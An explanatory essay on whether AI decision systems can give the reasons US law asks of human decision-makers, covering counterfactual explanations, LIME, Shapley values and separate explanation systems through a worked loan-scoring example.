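# Whether AI systems can give the explanations the law asks of human decision-makers, and what a separate explanation system would involve

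## What the law asks human decision-makers to explain

Lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. When a person makes such a decision, the law sometimes requires that person or their institution to give reasons. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI system can meet the same requirement, and about what would count as meeting it.

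In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kortz wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* on behalf of a working group of ten legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The group concluded that AI systems could often give the level of explanation the law expects of people, though doing so would sometimes be a considerable practical burden. It recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard for now. Some computer scientists object that nobody can truthfully explain a model too complicated for a person to read, and some legal scholars object that a legal reason is more than a list of the inputs that mattered.

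The law is rather uneven in the explanations it requires of people. The examples below come from United States law.

### Explanation and transparency

Suppose a bank turns down a woman's application for a $15,000 loan because of a score from an AI system. This report calls a system that produces a decision, or the score behind it, the decision model. The bank could provide transparency, which means disclosing how the system works in general, by publishing the model's code, the several hundred variables it takes in and the weight of each. An explanation is an account a person can understand of how particular inputs led to a particular decision. For example, the bank could tell her that her existing debts take up 45% of her income, and that this led to the refusal far more than anything else in her file.

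The bank can provide its model's code and an explanation of its decision separately. Most applicants who received only the code would not learn why they were refused. An applicant who received only the explanation would know what to dispute, such as a debt the bank counted that she had already paid off, and the bank would not have to disclose its model. Similarly, a human loan officer's reason for refusing an applicant is separate from the officer's lending manual.

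US credit law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit, and European law grants some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. But duties to give reasons are much older than these laws, and most developed to govern human decision-makers.

### When a decision calls for an explanation

People explain few of their decisions, and explaining all of them would leave little time for anything else. On the Harvard group's reading, society demands an explanation when three conditions all hold: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone could correct it, compensate for it or avoid repeating it if they knew it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error.

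The refused loan meets the first condition, and it meets the second as long as the bank can reconsider. The third depends on the facts. If the applicant earns little and owes a lot, the refusal is unsurprising. But if the same bank gave a loan last week to her brother, who has the same income and debts, she has reason to ask for an explanation.

These conditions have rough counterparts in two doctrines of American procedure. One is standing, the rule that a person needs a sufficient personal stake in a dispute before a federal court will hear it. The Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* lists three things a plaintiff must show: a distinct injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court's remedy would correct it. The injury requirement corresponds to the condition that the decision affects someone else, and the remedy requirement to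 the condition that knowing of an error would be useful. The leading modern statement of the rule is the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which conservationists challenged a federal rule because they said it endangered animals abroad. Two of their members had travelled to see the animals and hoped to return some day. The Court held that hoping to return at no set date was not an injury, so the government did not have to defend its rule on the merits.

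The other doctrine is the burden of production, which corresponds to the need for some ground of suspicion. Merriam-Webster's *Burden of production* defines it as the responsibility of a party raising an issue to produce evidence "sufficient to support a favorable finding" on that issue. A plaintiff who doesn't can lose before the other side has to answer. If the loan applicant only asserts that the bank discriminates against women, her case will probably end there, but the bank will have to respond if she can show that it lent to men with finances like hers.

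The match is only partial, though, because standing and the burden of production determine who can start a lawsuit and keep it going. They do not affect duties to explain that arise without a lawsuit and without any suspicion. A federal judge has to give reasons for every sentence, even one nobody doubts, partly so the defendant can find out whether there is anything to suspect. The third condition therefore explains when people ask for an explanation better than it explains when the law requires one in advance.

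### Judges, agencies and employers

Sentencing is the clearest case of a duty to explain. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a federal court must "state in open court the reasons" for the particular sentence it imposes. When a trial judge gave no reasons in *United States v. Rosa* (2020), an appeals court found plain error, even though the defendant had not objected at the time. Criminal Legal News' *District Court's Failure to Offer Explanation for Its Sentence Constitutes Plain Error* reports that the appeals court said the duty exists so that the defendant learns why he received the sentence, a higher court can review it, and the public can see why the court chose it.

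A sentencing judge need only show an appeals court that he considered the arguments and had a reasoned basis for his choice, according to Justice Breyer's opinion in *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018). The defendant was serving 135 months for a methamphetamine offence, the bottom of the range that the federal sentencing guidelines then recommended. The Sentencing Commission later lowered the range to 108 to 135 months, and he asked for 108. The judge gave him 114, using a standard form with a box ticked to certify that he had considered the motion and the relevant factors. The Supreme Court found this sufficient by five votes to three. Breyer noted that the judge had emphasised the quantity of the drug and the damage it does at the original hearing, and thought it unsurprising that he would choose a sentence slightly above the new minimum.

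Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, objected that nobody could tell from the form why the man had received the bottom of the old range but not the bottom of the new one. He wanted a slightly longer form, with boxes for the factors that most often bear on a sentence, and thought this would meet the objection in most cases. Even the justices who asked for more would often have accepted a ticked list of factors. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to get legal explanations from a machine, but the case concerned a sentence reduction with a full hearing already on the record. Breyer himself acknowledged that the bare form might not be enough in a case with different facts.

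Federal agencies also have to give reasons when they adopt policy. Their officials are mostly unelected, yet their rules bind the public much as statutes do. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how agencies make rules, requires an agency to take comments from interested people and then include with the rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. An agency that later changes its position has to do a little more. Under the test the Supreme Court restated in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, it must show that it knows it is changing position, offer good reasons for the new policy and consider those who had relied on the old one. The Harvard group points out that some national security decisions are exempt from the duty to give reasons, and that courts generally defer to an agency once it has shown that its decision was not arbitrary. Courts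 do not usually ask whether the policy is the best available.

An employer may have to justify a job requirement because of its statistical effect on a group of workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white ones, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, the court ruled unanimously that such practices are illegal, whatever the employer intended, unless they relate to job performance. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Waxman, Lee and colleagues) quotes the test, which requires the practice to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The brief concerns a transit authority's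 cutoff score on an entry-level test, and women said the cutoff worked against them.

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sets out what each side must prove. The plaintiff must first show, generally by statistical comparison, that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary, and may still lose if a less harmful alternative would have worked. Shifting the burden at that point is sensible because the statistics give grounds for suspicion and the employer knows why it uses the practice.

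In a disparate-impact case, the employer has to persuade the court, not merely put forward evidence. When a worker alleges deliberate discrimination, the employer has only the lighter burden of production. Once the worker has made out an initial case, the employer need only state a legitimate reason for what it did, and the worker then tries to show that this reason is a pretext. The employer is explaining one decision about one person, whereas in a disparate-impact case it is defending a general practice, and explaining why a particular applicant failed the test would not help it much.

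Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened lately. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact liability a low priority, according to *Proving Business Necessity, Disparate Impact*, a guide from the commercial legal-services site UpCounsel. Private suits under Title VII continue, so employers still need their justifications.

### Juries, couples and manufacturers

A jury can take away a person's liberty or a company's fortune without explaining its decision. Even when all three of the Harvard group's conditions hold, the law does not compel jurors to say why they believed one witness over another. The group reports two justifications. Jurors who had to answer to the public might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and if losing parties could challenge the jury's reasoning, trials would drag on and public confidence in their outcomes would suffer.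 In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception, letting a trial court look into deliberations where a juror had clearly stated that he relied on a racial stereotype to convict.

American courts used to require a spouse seeking a divorce to prove a fault such as adultery or cruelty, and couples who had agreed to part sometimes invented one. California adopted no-fault divorce in 1969, and the other states followed. Spouses can now end a marriage without justifying the decision to a judge, because the law has come to treat it as theirs to make and because an explanation that cannot change the result has little use. Judges still ask for reasons when someone else's interests are at stake, as in child custody.

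Under strict liability, by contrast, the maker of a defective product has to compensate the people it injures even if the maker took every reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the maker's reasons for its decisions don't matter, because even good ones would not excuse it from paying. The usual rationale is that manufacturers are better able than their customers to prevent such injuries and to spread the cost of those that still happen. The maker's reasoning becomes relevant again in many states when the complaint is about a product's design, because courts there ask whether a safer design was feasible.

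No single principle accounts for all these cases. The Harvard group's list of relevant factors includes the nature of the decision, how open the decision-maker is to outside pressure, social norms, and the costs and benefits of explaining. It also includes some historical accident, which seems right.

### Genuine reasons and convincing ones

Where the law does require reasons, it may also matter whether they are the real ones. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found from the record that Ross had moved to reinstate the question within a week or so of taking office, with no sign of concern for voting rights, and that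 his staff had tried to get other agencies to ask for the data before they settled on the voting rights rationale. The Court held that the stated reason could not adequately explain the decision. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," the majority wrote, as quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*.

The stated reason was respectable, and another official might have acted on it, but in the Court's view Ross had not. The case shows that a good reason for a decision may not be the actual reason. Courts can detect this only some of the time, since people's accounts of their own motives are not always reliable.

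Explanations of a machine's decision have three separate properties. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it predicts what the decision model outputs, including on nearby cases. It has computational faithfulness if it describes the steps by which the model reached its output. Its plausibility is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful. For example, the applicant may believe the bank's statement that her debts led to the refusal. If the model would approve her once she had paid the debts down, the statement also passes a test of behavioural faithfulness. Neither her belief nor the test result establishes how the model computed its score.

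It is unclear which of these properties the law needs. Kennedy's longer form would have recorded the factors that influenced the judge. The employer in a disparate-impact case has to justify a practice, and Ross had to give his actual reason for acting. Doshi-Velez and Kortz think such demands share a common core, which is to explain whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. Their case for machine explanation depends on that common core.

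## The case that AI systems can answer the same questions

Doshi-Velez and Kortz express what these legal demands have in common as three questions, and an explanation has to answer at least one of them. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same decision?

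A list of main factors lets a court check that a judge considered the child's interests in a custody case, or that a prosecutor ignored race. Sometimes a decision-maker may use a piece of information for some purposes but not others, as American colleges then could with an applicant's race. Finding such a factor on the list proves little, so one needs the second question to learn what difference it made. Comparing similar cases tests for consistency. A bank may properly consider income, but people will stop trusting it if income counts heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for the next.

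All three questions concern how a decision model's inputs relate to its outputs, and anyone who can run the model can investigate that by changing the inputs and observing the outputs. The Harvard group argues that tracing the flow of bits through the model is unnecessary, just as a court that asks a loan officer why he refused an application neither needs nor could use an account of the signals in his neurons.

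### Examining one refusal from the outside

Suppose a lender's decision model takes three inputs: yearly income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of missed payments. It computes

score = income − debt − 10 × missed payments

and approves the loan when the score is at least 20. Applicant A has an income of 50, debts of 25 and one missed payment, which gives a score of 15, so the lender refuses. Applicant B is identical except for having missed no payments. B scores 25 and gets the loan. An examiner who does not know the rule can submit invented applications and read off the score and the decision.

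To find the main factors, the examiner starts from A's application and changes one input at a time. Adding 1 to income raises the score from 15 to 16. Taking 1 off the debt does the same, and removing the missed payment raises the score to 25. All three inputs therefore affected the score, and the single missed payment lowered it as much as $10,000 of debt did. But clearing A's debts would add 25 points, so whether the missed payment is the main factor depends on which changes are compared. The group wants factors ranked by significance where possible, but an examiner has to choose how large a change in one input to compare with a given change in another.

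These answers apply to A and to people like A, which makes the explanation local. Someone with an income of 30, debts of 25 and no missed payments would score 5, and the lender would refuse that person for reasons unrelated to missed payments. The group also expects an explanation to remain valid when the facts change slightly. If the lender tells an applicant that income decided the outcome and the applicant's income then rises, a refusal on the same ground would be hard to accept. The group does not expect an explanation to apply to very different cases. An account of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should still apply to a slightly less frail one, but not to a young cancer patient.

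The second question takes only a few more trials. The lender would have approved A with no missed payments, with an income of 55 or with debts of 20. An income of 53 would not have been enough. American courts already reason this way about causes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether employers who dismissed workers for being gay or transgender had dismissed them because of sex. It said the traditional test of causation directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court added that an event often has several such causes, as when a car accident happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. A's refusal has three: the missed payments, the income and the debts.

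Employment law also has a less demanding test, under which a worker can win by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. An examiner who can see scores can look for this kind of influence too. For example, an applicant with an income of 50, debts of 45 and one missed payment scores −5. Without the missed payment the score would be 5, and the lender would still refuse. The missed payment lowered the score without changing the decision, so an examiner who could see only the two refusals would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

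A and B got different answers because their payment records differ. The applications are otherwise the same, and giving A's application B's record turns the refusal into an approval. Where two applicants differ in several ways, the examiner can swap the differences one by one. The examiner can also easily check that the lender treats income consistently, because adding 1 to either applicant's income adds 1 to the score.

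About ten trial applications answer all three questions, and the examiner never needs to see the rule.

### Finding the nearest different outcome

Real decision models can have hundreds of inputs, and trying changes by hand soon becomes hopeless. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the second question into a search that a computer can carry out. Their explanations are counterfactuals: the model gave this score because certain inputs had these values, and if those inputs had had other values, with everything else unchanged, it would have given a different score. Ideally the other values should be as close as possible to the real ones. They find them by solving

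$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original application and *x′* is an altered version of it. *f_w(x′)* is the score the model gives the altered version, with its trained weights *w* fixed, and *y′* is the score the applicant needed. The first part of the formula penalises altered applications that miss the needed score, and the second part, *d*, penalises those that differ greatly from the original. *λ* sets the weight of the first part. In practice the computer finds the best *x′* for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats until the score is close enough to the needed score.

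The result depends on how one measures distance. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This adds up the change in each input *k*, divided by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in an input that varies widely from person to person. Adding up the differences rather than their squares also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two inputs and so are easier to communicate.

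For A, the needed score is 20. Suppose that among the lender's past applicants the median absolute deviation is 12 for income, 8 for debt and 1 for missed payments. Three single changes would get A the loan:

| Change to A's application | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 50 to 55 | 20 | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| Debt falls from 25 to 20 | 20 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Missed payments fall from 1 to 0 | 25 | 1/1 = 1 |

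The nearest is the change in income, so the lender would tell A that it refused the loan because A's income was $50,000, and that it would have approved the loan at $55,000. (Strictly, the formula also penalises a score above 20, which a lender would not mind.)

A different group of past applicants could have produced a different explanation. If their incomes had varied less, with a deviation of 4 instead of 12, the change in income would have had a distance of 1.25, and the lender would have told A about debt instead. If more than half of them had never missed a payment, the deviation for missed payments would be zero, and the formula would need another scale. The statements about income and debt would both be true of A, but the choice between them depends on the measure of distance, not on how the model treated A. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals.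 A, for example, may be unable to earn another $5,000 but able to pay off that much debt.

A search of this kind can also produce impossible values, such as half a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues had this problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission-test scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced fractions and negative numbers. They solved this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, the resulting counterfactual raised the test score from 28.0 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. This showed that the network's prediction for this student depended on race, without anyone having to interpret its 941 weights.

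The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions. A counterfactual reveals some of the inputs a decision depended on and can leave out others. If A hears only about income, A will not learn that the missed payment mattered. The method also treats each input as if it could change independently, but in practice a better-paid job may come with a move and a larger mortgage. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

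### Trade secrets

Companies may resist explaining a decision for fear of exposing a model that was expensive to develop. The group replies that the lender can tell A why it refused the loan without revealing the model's internal contents.

That is more convincing for one explanation than for many. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows that an outsider can use counterfactuals to build a close copy of a model, even with a small number of queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how few counterfactuals can be enough when the model is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's. One is enough if it is the nearest counterfactual in ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change reveals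 the relative weights, and the point where the path meets the boundary reveals the threshold. With a distance like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, the outsider needs at most one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or four for a rule with three inputs.

These results assume that every input can take any value and that the outsider can choose which cases to ask about. But missed payments come in whole numbers, and A can normally ask only about A's own case. Lists of influential inputs also seem to reveal less about a model than counterfactuals do. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested ranked lists of this kind on six datasets and found that they did not systematically help an outsider copy a model beyond what its ordinary predictions allowed. A lender that explains one decision to one applicant therefore risks little. It risks much more if it lets strangers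 request unlimited counterfactuals, particularly when its rule is simple.

### A similar standard for people and machines

People have one clear advantage over AI systems in that they can explain a decision without having prepared to. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis at the time can still give them later if the diagnosis was wrong and the patient sues. An AI system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers arranged for one, and they may have chosen to delete the data to save space or protect privacy. Kortz said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, which announced the group's paper, that people naturally describe their thinking in terms of cause and effect, "although not always with great accuracy". AI systems, he said, need designers who plan for explanation from the start.

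An examiner can repeat an AI system's decision exactly, provided the records exist, but cannot do this with a loan officer, who will remember an applicant's first application when he sees the second and may guess why someone is asking. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) rests much of its case on this difference. It concedes that reading an algorithm's code often doesn't reveal what the algorithm will do, but argues that an examiner can run it with an applicant's features changed. Asking a person the same question is close to pointless, on this account, because people lie about their motives and often do not know them. Lawyers can still investigate human decision-makers through testimony and tests for bias, but *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that this almost certainly costs more than examining a decision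 model.

The group also points out that AI systems do not feel social pressure, and concludes that the law need not exempt them from explaining their decisions the way it exempts juries. This answers the worry that having to explain would lead to popular verdicts, but not the worry that it would draw out trials, since losing parties could challenge a machine's reasoning too.

The group recommends a similar and fairly modest standard for AI systems, which should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to explain it. A lower standard would let a bank escape its duties by handing its decisions to software, while a higher one would make companies spend money on explanations that nobody legally needs. The group gives the example of a toaster that detects when bread is ready, a feature the manufacturer might not offer if the toaster had to explain its decisions. Small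 companies would find the engineering hardest to afford, and some firms might choose a worse model because it was easier to explain. For loans, however, the group thinks society might accept slightly less accuracy to be able to check for discrimination.

The group admitted that it had little data on what explanations would cost. It expected the standard to change with new evidence, perhaps becoming stricter for machines in some situations and for people in others.

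### When statistics or proof would work better

Explanation is only one way of holding a system to account. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots do, that is a good reason to use it, even if nobody can explain a particular landing. The group favours such statistical evidence where people agree on what counts as a good outcome and can tolerate some bad ones while the evidence accumulates. It might also choose statistics over explanation when a version of the system that cannot produce explanations makes fewer mistakes overall, as long as someone checks that the mistakes do not fall mainly on protected groups.

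Some discrimination shows up only in statistics. A lender could have a plausible reason for each woman it refused and still approve women less often than men with similar finances. Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. But approval rates for thousands of people cannot show whether the lender was right to refuse a particular applicant.

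In rarer cases, a mathematical proof can do better than either. People can trust an encryption system because proofs support it, and a lottery is fair if the draw follows the agreed procedure, even though nobody can fully explain why a particular number came up. The group calls proof the gold standard where both the problem and its solution can be defined exactly. Most decisions about people can't be defined that way. For example, it would be difficult to write down everything that makes a loan decision correct.

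The group recommends explanation for these less well-defined problems, especially when the inputs may be wrong. Suppose the missed payment in A's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender's approval statistics would look normal, and a proof that its software applies the rule correctly would still be valid. A would discover the mistake only by learning that a missed payment had counted against the application.

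### What the argument assumes

The lender's rule is an easy case. If the lender would approve A at an income of 55, it would also approve A at 56 or 60. The group expects most AI systems to behave roughly this way, because designers already train them to have fairly simple boundaries between decisions. A model whose output changes sharply when its inputs change slightly tends to predict badly.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, however, that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, give a photograph a completely different label. Finding such a change is essentially the same calculation as finding a counterfactual. The result is true of the model but useless as an explanation, since it seems to describe an image slightly outside the range of real ones. They conclude that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images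 without further research. The models in their own demonstrations had few inputs, three for the law students and eight for predicting diabetes.

The examiner also needs inputs that people can ask about in ordinary terms, such as income and debt. The individual pixels in a camera image do not correspond to anything a court would ask about. The group accepts that translating such inputs into ordinary terms is a real technical problem, and thinks it will be easiest where the law lists the relevant terms in advance.

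The lender must also have kept A's application exactly as the model received it, together with the version of the model that made the decision, because a retrained model might treat the same application differently. Kleinberg and colleagues would have the law require these records, and the training data as well. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also note that when records are missing in other lawsuits, courts can already draw inferences against the party that should have been able to produce them.

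## The case for a separate explanation system, and what it consists of

An examiner can explain why the lender refused A by running about ten trials on its model by hand. A lender that refuses thousands of people a month would need software to do the same job. Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommend that regulators treat this software as a separate system from the decision model, and outline how the two would fit together.

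### How the two systems fit together

The decision model takes an input *x*, such as A's application, and produces a prediction *ŷ*. Its designer wants *ŷ* to match the actual outcome, which for a lender is whether the applicant repays. The explanation system takes the same *x* and produces a rule, *e_x*, that a person can read. Applying this rule to *x* gives a second prediction, *ỹ*. Each rule is made for one case, so A and B may receive different rules.

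The rule has to match the model even where the model is wrong. If the model rejects a reliable borrower, the rule should reject that borrower too, because a rule that gave the right answer would hide the model's mistake.

Agreement on A's application alone would prove very little. The rule "refuse everyone" gives the same answer as the model for A, but it fails as soon as A's income rises to 55. The group therefore calls a rule locally faithful only if *ỹ* and *ŷ* also agree under small changes to *x*. A simple way to score this is to take *n* nearby cases, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and count how often the two agree:

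$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[e_x(z_i)=f(z_i)\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the decision model, and the term in brackets is 1 when the rule and the model give the same decision and 0 when they differ. The score measures behavioural faithfulness and gives no information about the steps inside the model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes explanation in much the same way. It treats any explanation of a complex model's prediction as a simpler model that approximates the original. It adds that a simple model needs no such approximation, since people can understand the model itself.

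### Why keep them apart

The main attraction of a separate explanation system is that it allows a more accurate decision model. The designer can build a model with hundreds of inputs and leave the simplifying to the explanation system. But if every decision needed a faithful explanation, the designer might still have to settle for a simpler model.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest that a regulator could instead require faithful explanations for a stated share of decisions, or only in certain contexts. The model could then use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. This is a reasonable way to supervise a lender, but less satisfactory for the applicants who don't get a faithful explanation. If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and meets a 95 per cent requirement, 5,000 people get no reliable reason, and they may well be the ones with unusual circumstances. Scoring at least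 identifies them, so the lender could pass their applications to a loan officer.

Separation also keeps the model's contents private, because an explainer can work from the model's answers alone. The group expects separation to let specialist firms compete to supply explanations, and the same product could serve many lenders. A lender could also keep using the same explainer after changing models, provided the explainer's method works on any model.

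A lender that chooses and pays its explainer has some reason to prefer explanations that attract few complaints. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that misleading explanations can look plausible. Customers could not easily tell a good explainer from a bad one, so competition among explainers would improve explanations only if somebody other than the lender scored them.

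### Records and access

An explanation system first needs records of A's application, the exact version of the model, the score, the threshold and the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that verifying such records may require some transparency. An outside explainer that only submits cases and reads the answers cannot tell whether it is testing the model that refused A or a cleaned-up version. The developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the model's file. The code would reveal nothing useful about the model, but an inspector with access to the file could later use it to check that nobody had swapped the file.

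Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a language model picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. To reproduce one decision, the lender would also have to store the random draws, or at least everything needed to repeat them.

The explainer also needs the right to query the model. A lender that built its own model can grant this, but many firms buy theirs. The Bank of England surveyed 118 firms jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI applications. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 34 per cent said they completely understood the technology they had, and 46 per cent said they partly understood it, largely because of models bought from suppliers.

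The next survey, published in October 2026, found that 39 per cent of all systems, and 53 per cent of those the firms considered most important, came from outside the firms, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The two surveys are not strictly comparable because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. A lender that uses an outside system can query the model only as far as its contract allows. Lewis Silkin finds that contract negotiations now concentrate on audit rights, information about model behaviour, and the handling of model updates, which are roughly the rights an explanation system would need.

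Bank supervisors have disagreed about what a firm should do when it cannot get such information. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, American guidance from 2011 lets banks rely more heavily on sensitivity analysis, which means varying a model's inputs and recording how its output changes. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says a firm must not consider a bought-in model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. An explanation system that works by queries would suit the American approach but might not satisfy the Emirati one.

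### Nearby cases and ordinary terms

To test or fit a rule, the explainer has to generate made-up applicants who resemble the real one. Changing each input separately is easy with three inputs, but with three hundred it soon produces people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's training data included no one like that, so its answers for them are a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

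Some methods try to keep the invented cases realistic. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviews two that search for counterfactuals, CEM and DiCE. CEM penalises changes that lead away from the patterns in real data. DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals at once and can respect limits on what may change. The paper rates both highly for naming only inputs that affect the decision, but gives them the lowest mark for stability, so a small change to an application, or even a second run, may produce a rather different explanation.

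The explainer also needs a vocabulary that people use. Income, debt and missed payments are already familiar terms, but for camera images or long medical records, someone has to supply examples labelled with the right terms and train a system to recognise them.

### LIME

Once these parts are in place, the explainer can fit a rule. Two older methods still shape most of the work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the first in 2016 and called it LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model one can query. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the solution of

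$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

*G* is a family of simple models, and *g* is one candidate from it. The first term, *L*, measures how badly *g* matches the decision model *f* near the case *x*. The second, *Ω*, penalises complexity, so that the winner is short enough to read. For a weighted sum of inputs, they measure the mismatch as

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

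where *z* is an invented case as the model receives it and *z′* is the same case in terms a person understands. The weight *π_x(z)* shrinks as the distance *D* between the invented case and the real one grows, and *σ* sets how quickly it shrinks.

The published method was designed for text and images. It makes new cases by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and *z′* records which words or patches remain. For a loan application, one can vary the numbers instead, in which case *z* and *z′* are the same.

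Suppose LIME draws three neighbours of A, each identical to A except that one has an income of 55, one has no missed payments and one has an income of 80. The lender's model gives them scores of 20, 25 and 45. If *D* is the distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed, with the same deviations as before, and *σ* is 1, the neighbours' weights are about 0.84, 0.37 and 0.002. The third neighbour hardly counts because it is so unlike A.

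LIME repeats this for thousands of neighbours. It then selects at most *K* inputs and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the model's scores. With *K* set to 3, it would recover the lender's exact formula, which adds 1 for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 1 for each $1,000 of debt and 10 for each missed payment. With *K* set to 2, it would have to leave out one of these inputs. If the model's scoring has curves and thresholds, the fitted sum approximates the scores only near A. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting process also adds uncertainty.

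Even so, a rough fit can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly sorted 94 per cent of posts that were not in its training data. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the prediction depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The researchers found this flaw, which the accuracy figure did not reveal, without examining the model's internal workings.

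### Shapley values

The second method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. Each input receives an attribution, a number for its share of that difference:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

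*F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*. *f(S)* is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The bracket is the effect of switching input *i* to the applicant's value after the inputs in *S* have switched. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways *i* can come second, and 1/3 when *i* comes last.

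In this example, the reference applicant has an income of 60, debts of 20, no missed payments and a score of 40. (In practice, the method averages over many past applicants.) A scores 25 points lower, at 15. Replacing the reference applicant's income with A's lowers the score by 10 points, replacing the debts lowers it by 5, and adding A's missed payment lowers it by 10. The order of these changes doesn't matter here because the lender's formula adds its inputs together.

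Now suppose the lender ignored missed payments for anyone earning at least $55,000. Switching to A's missed payment before A's income would change nothing, but switching to it afterwards would lower the score by 10 points. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the missed payment receives −5. Income receives −15, the average of −10 and −20, and debt still receives −5. The total is again −25.

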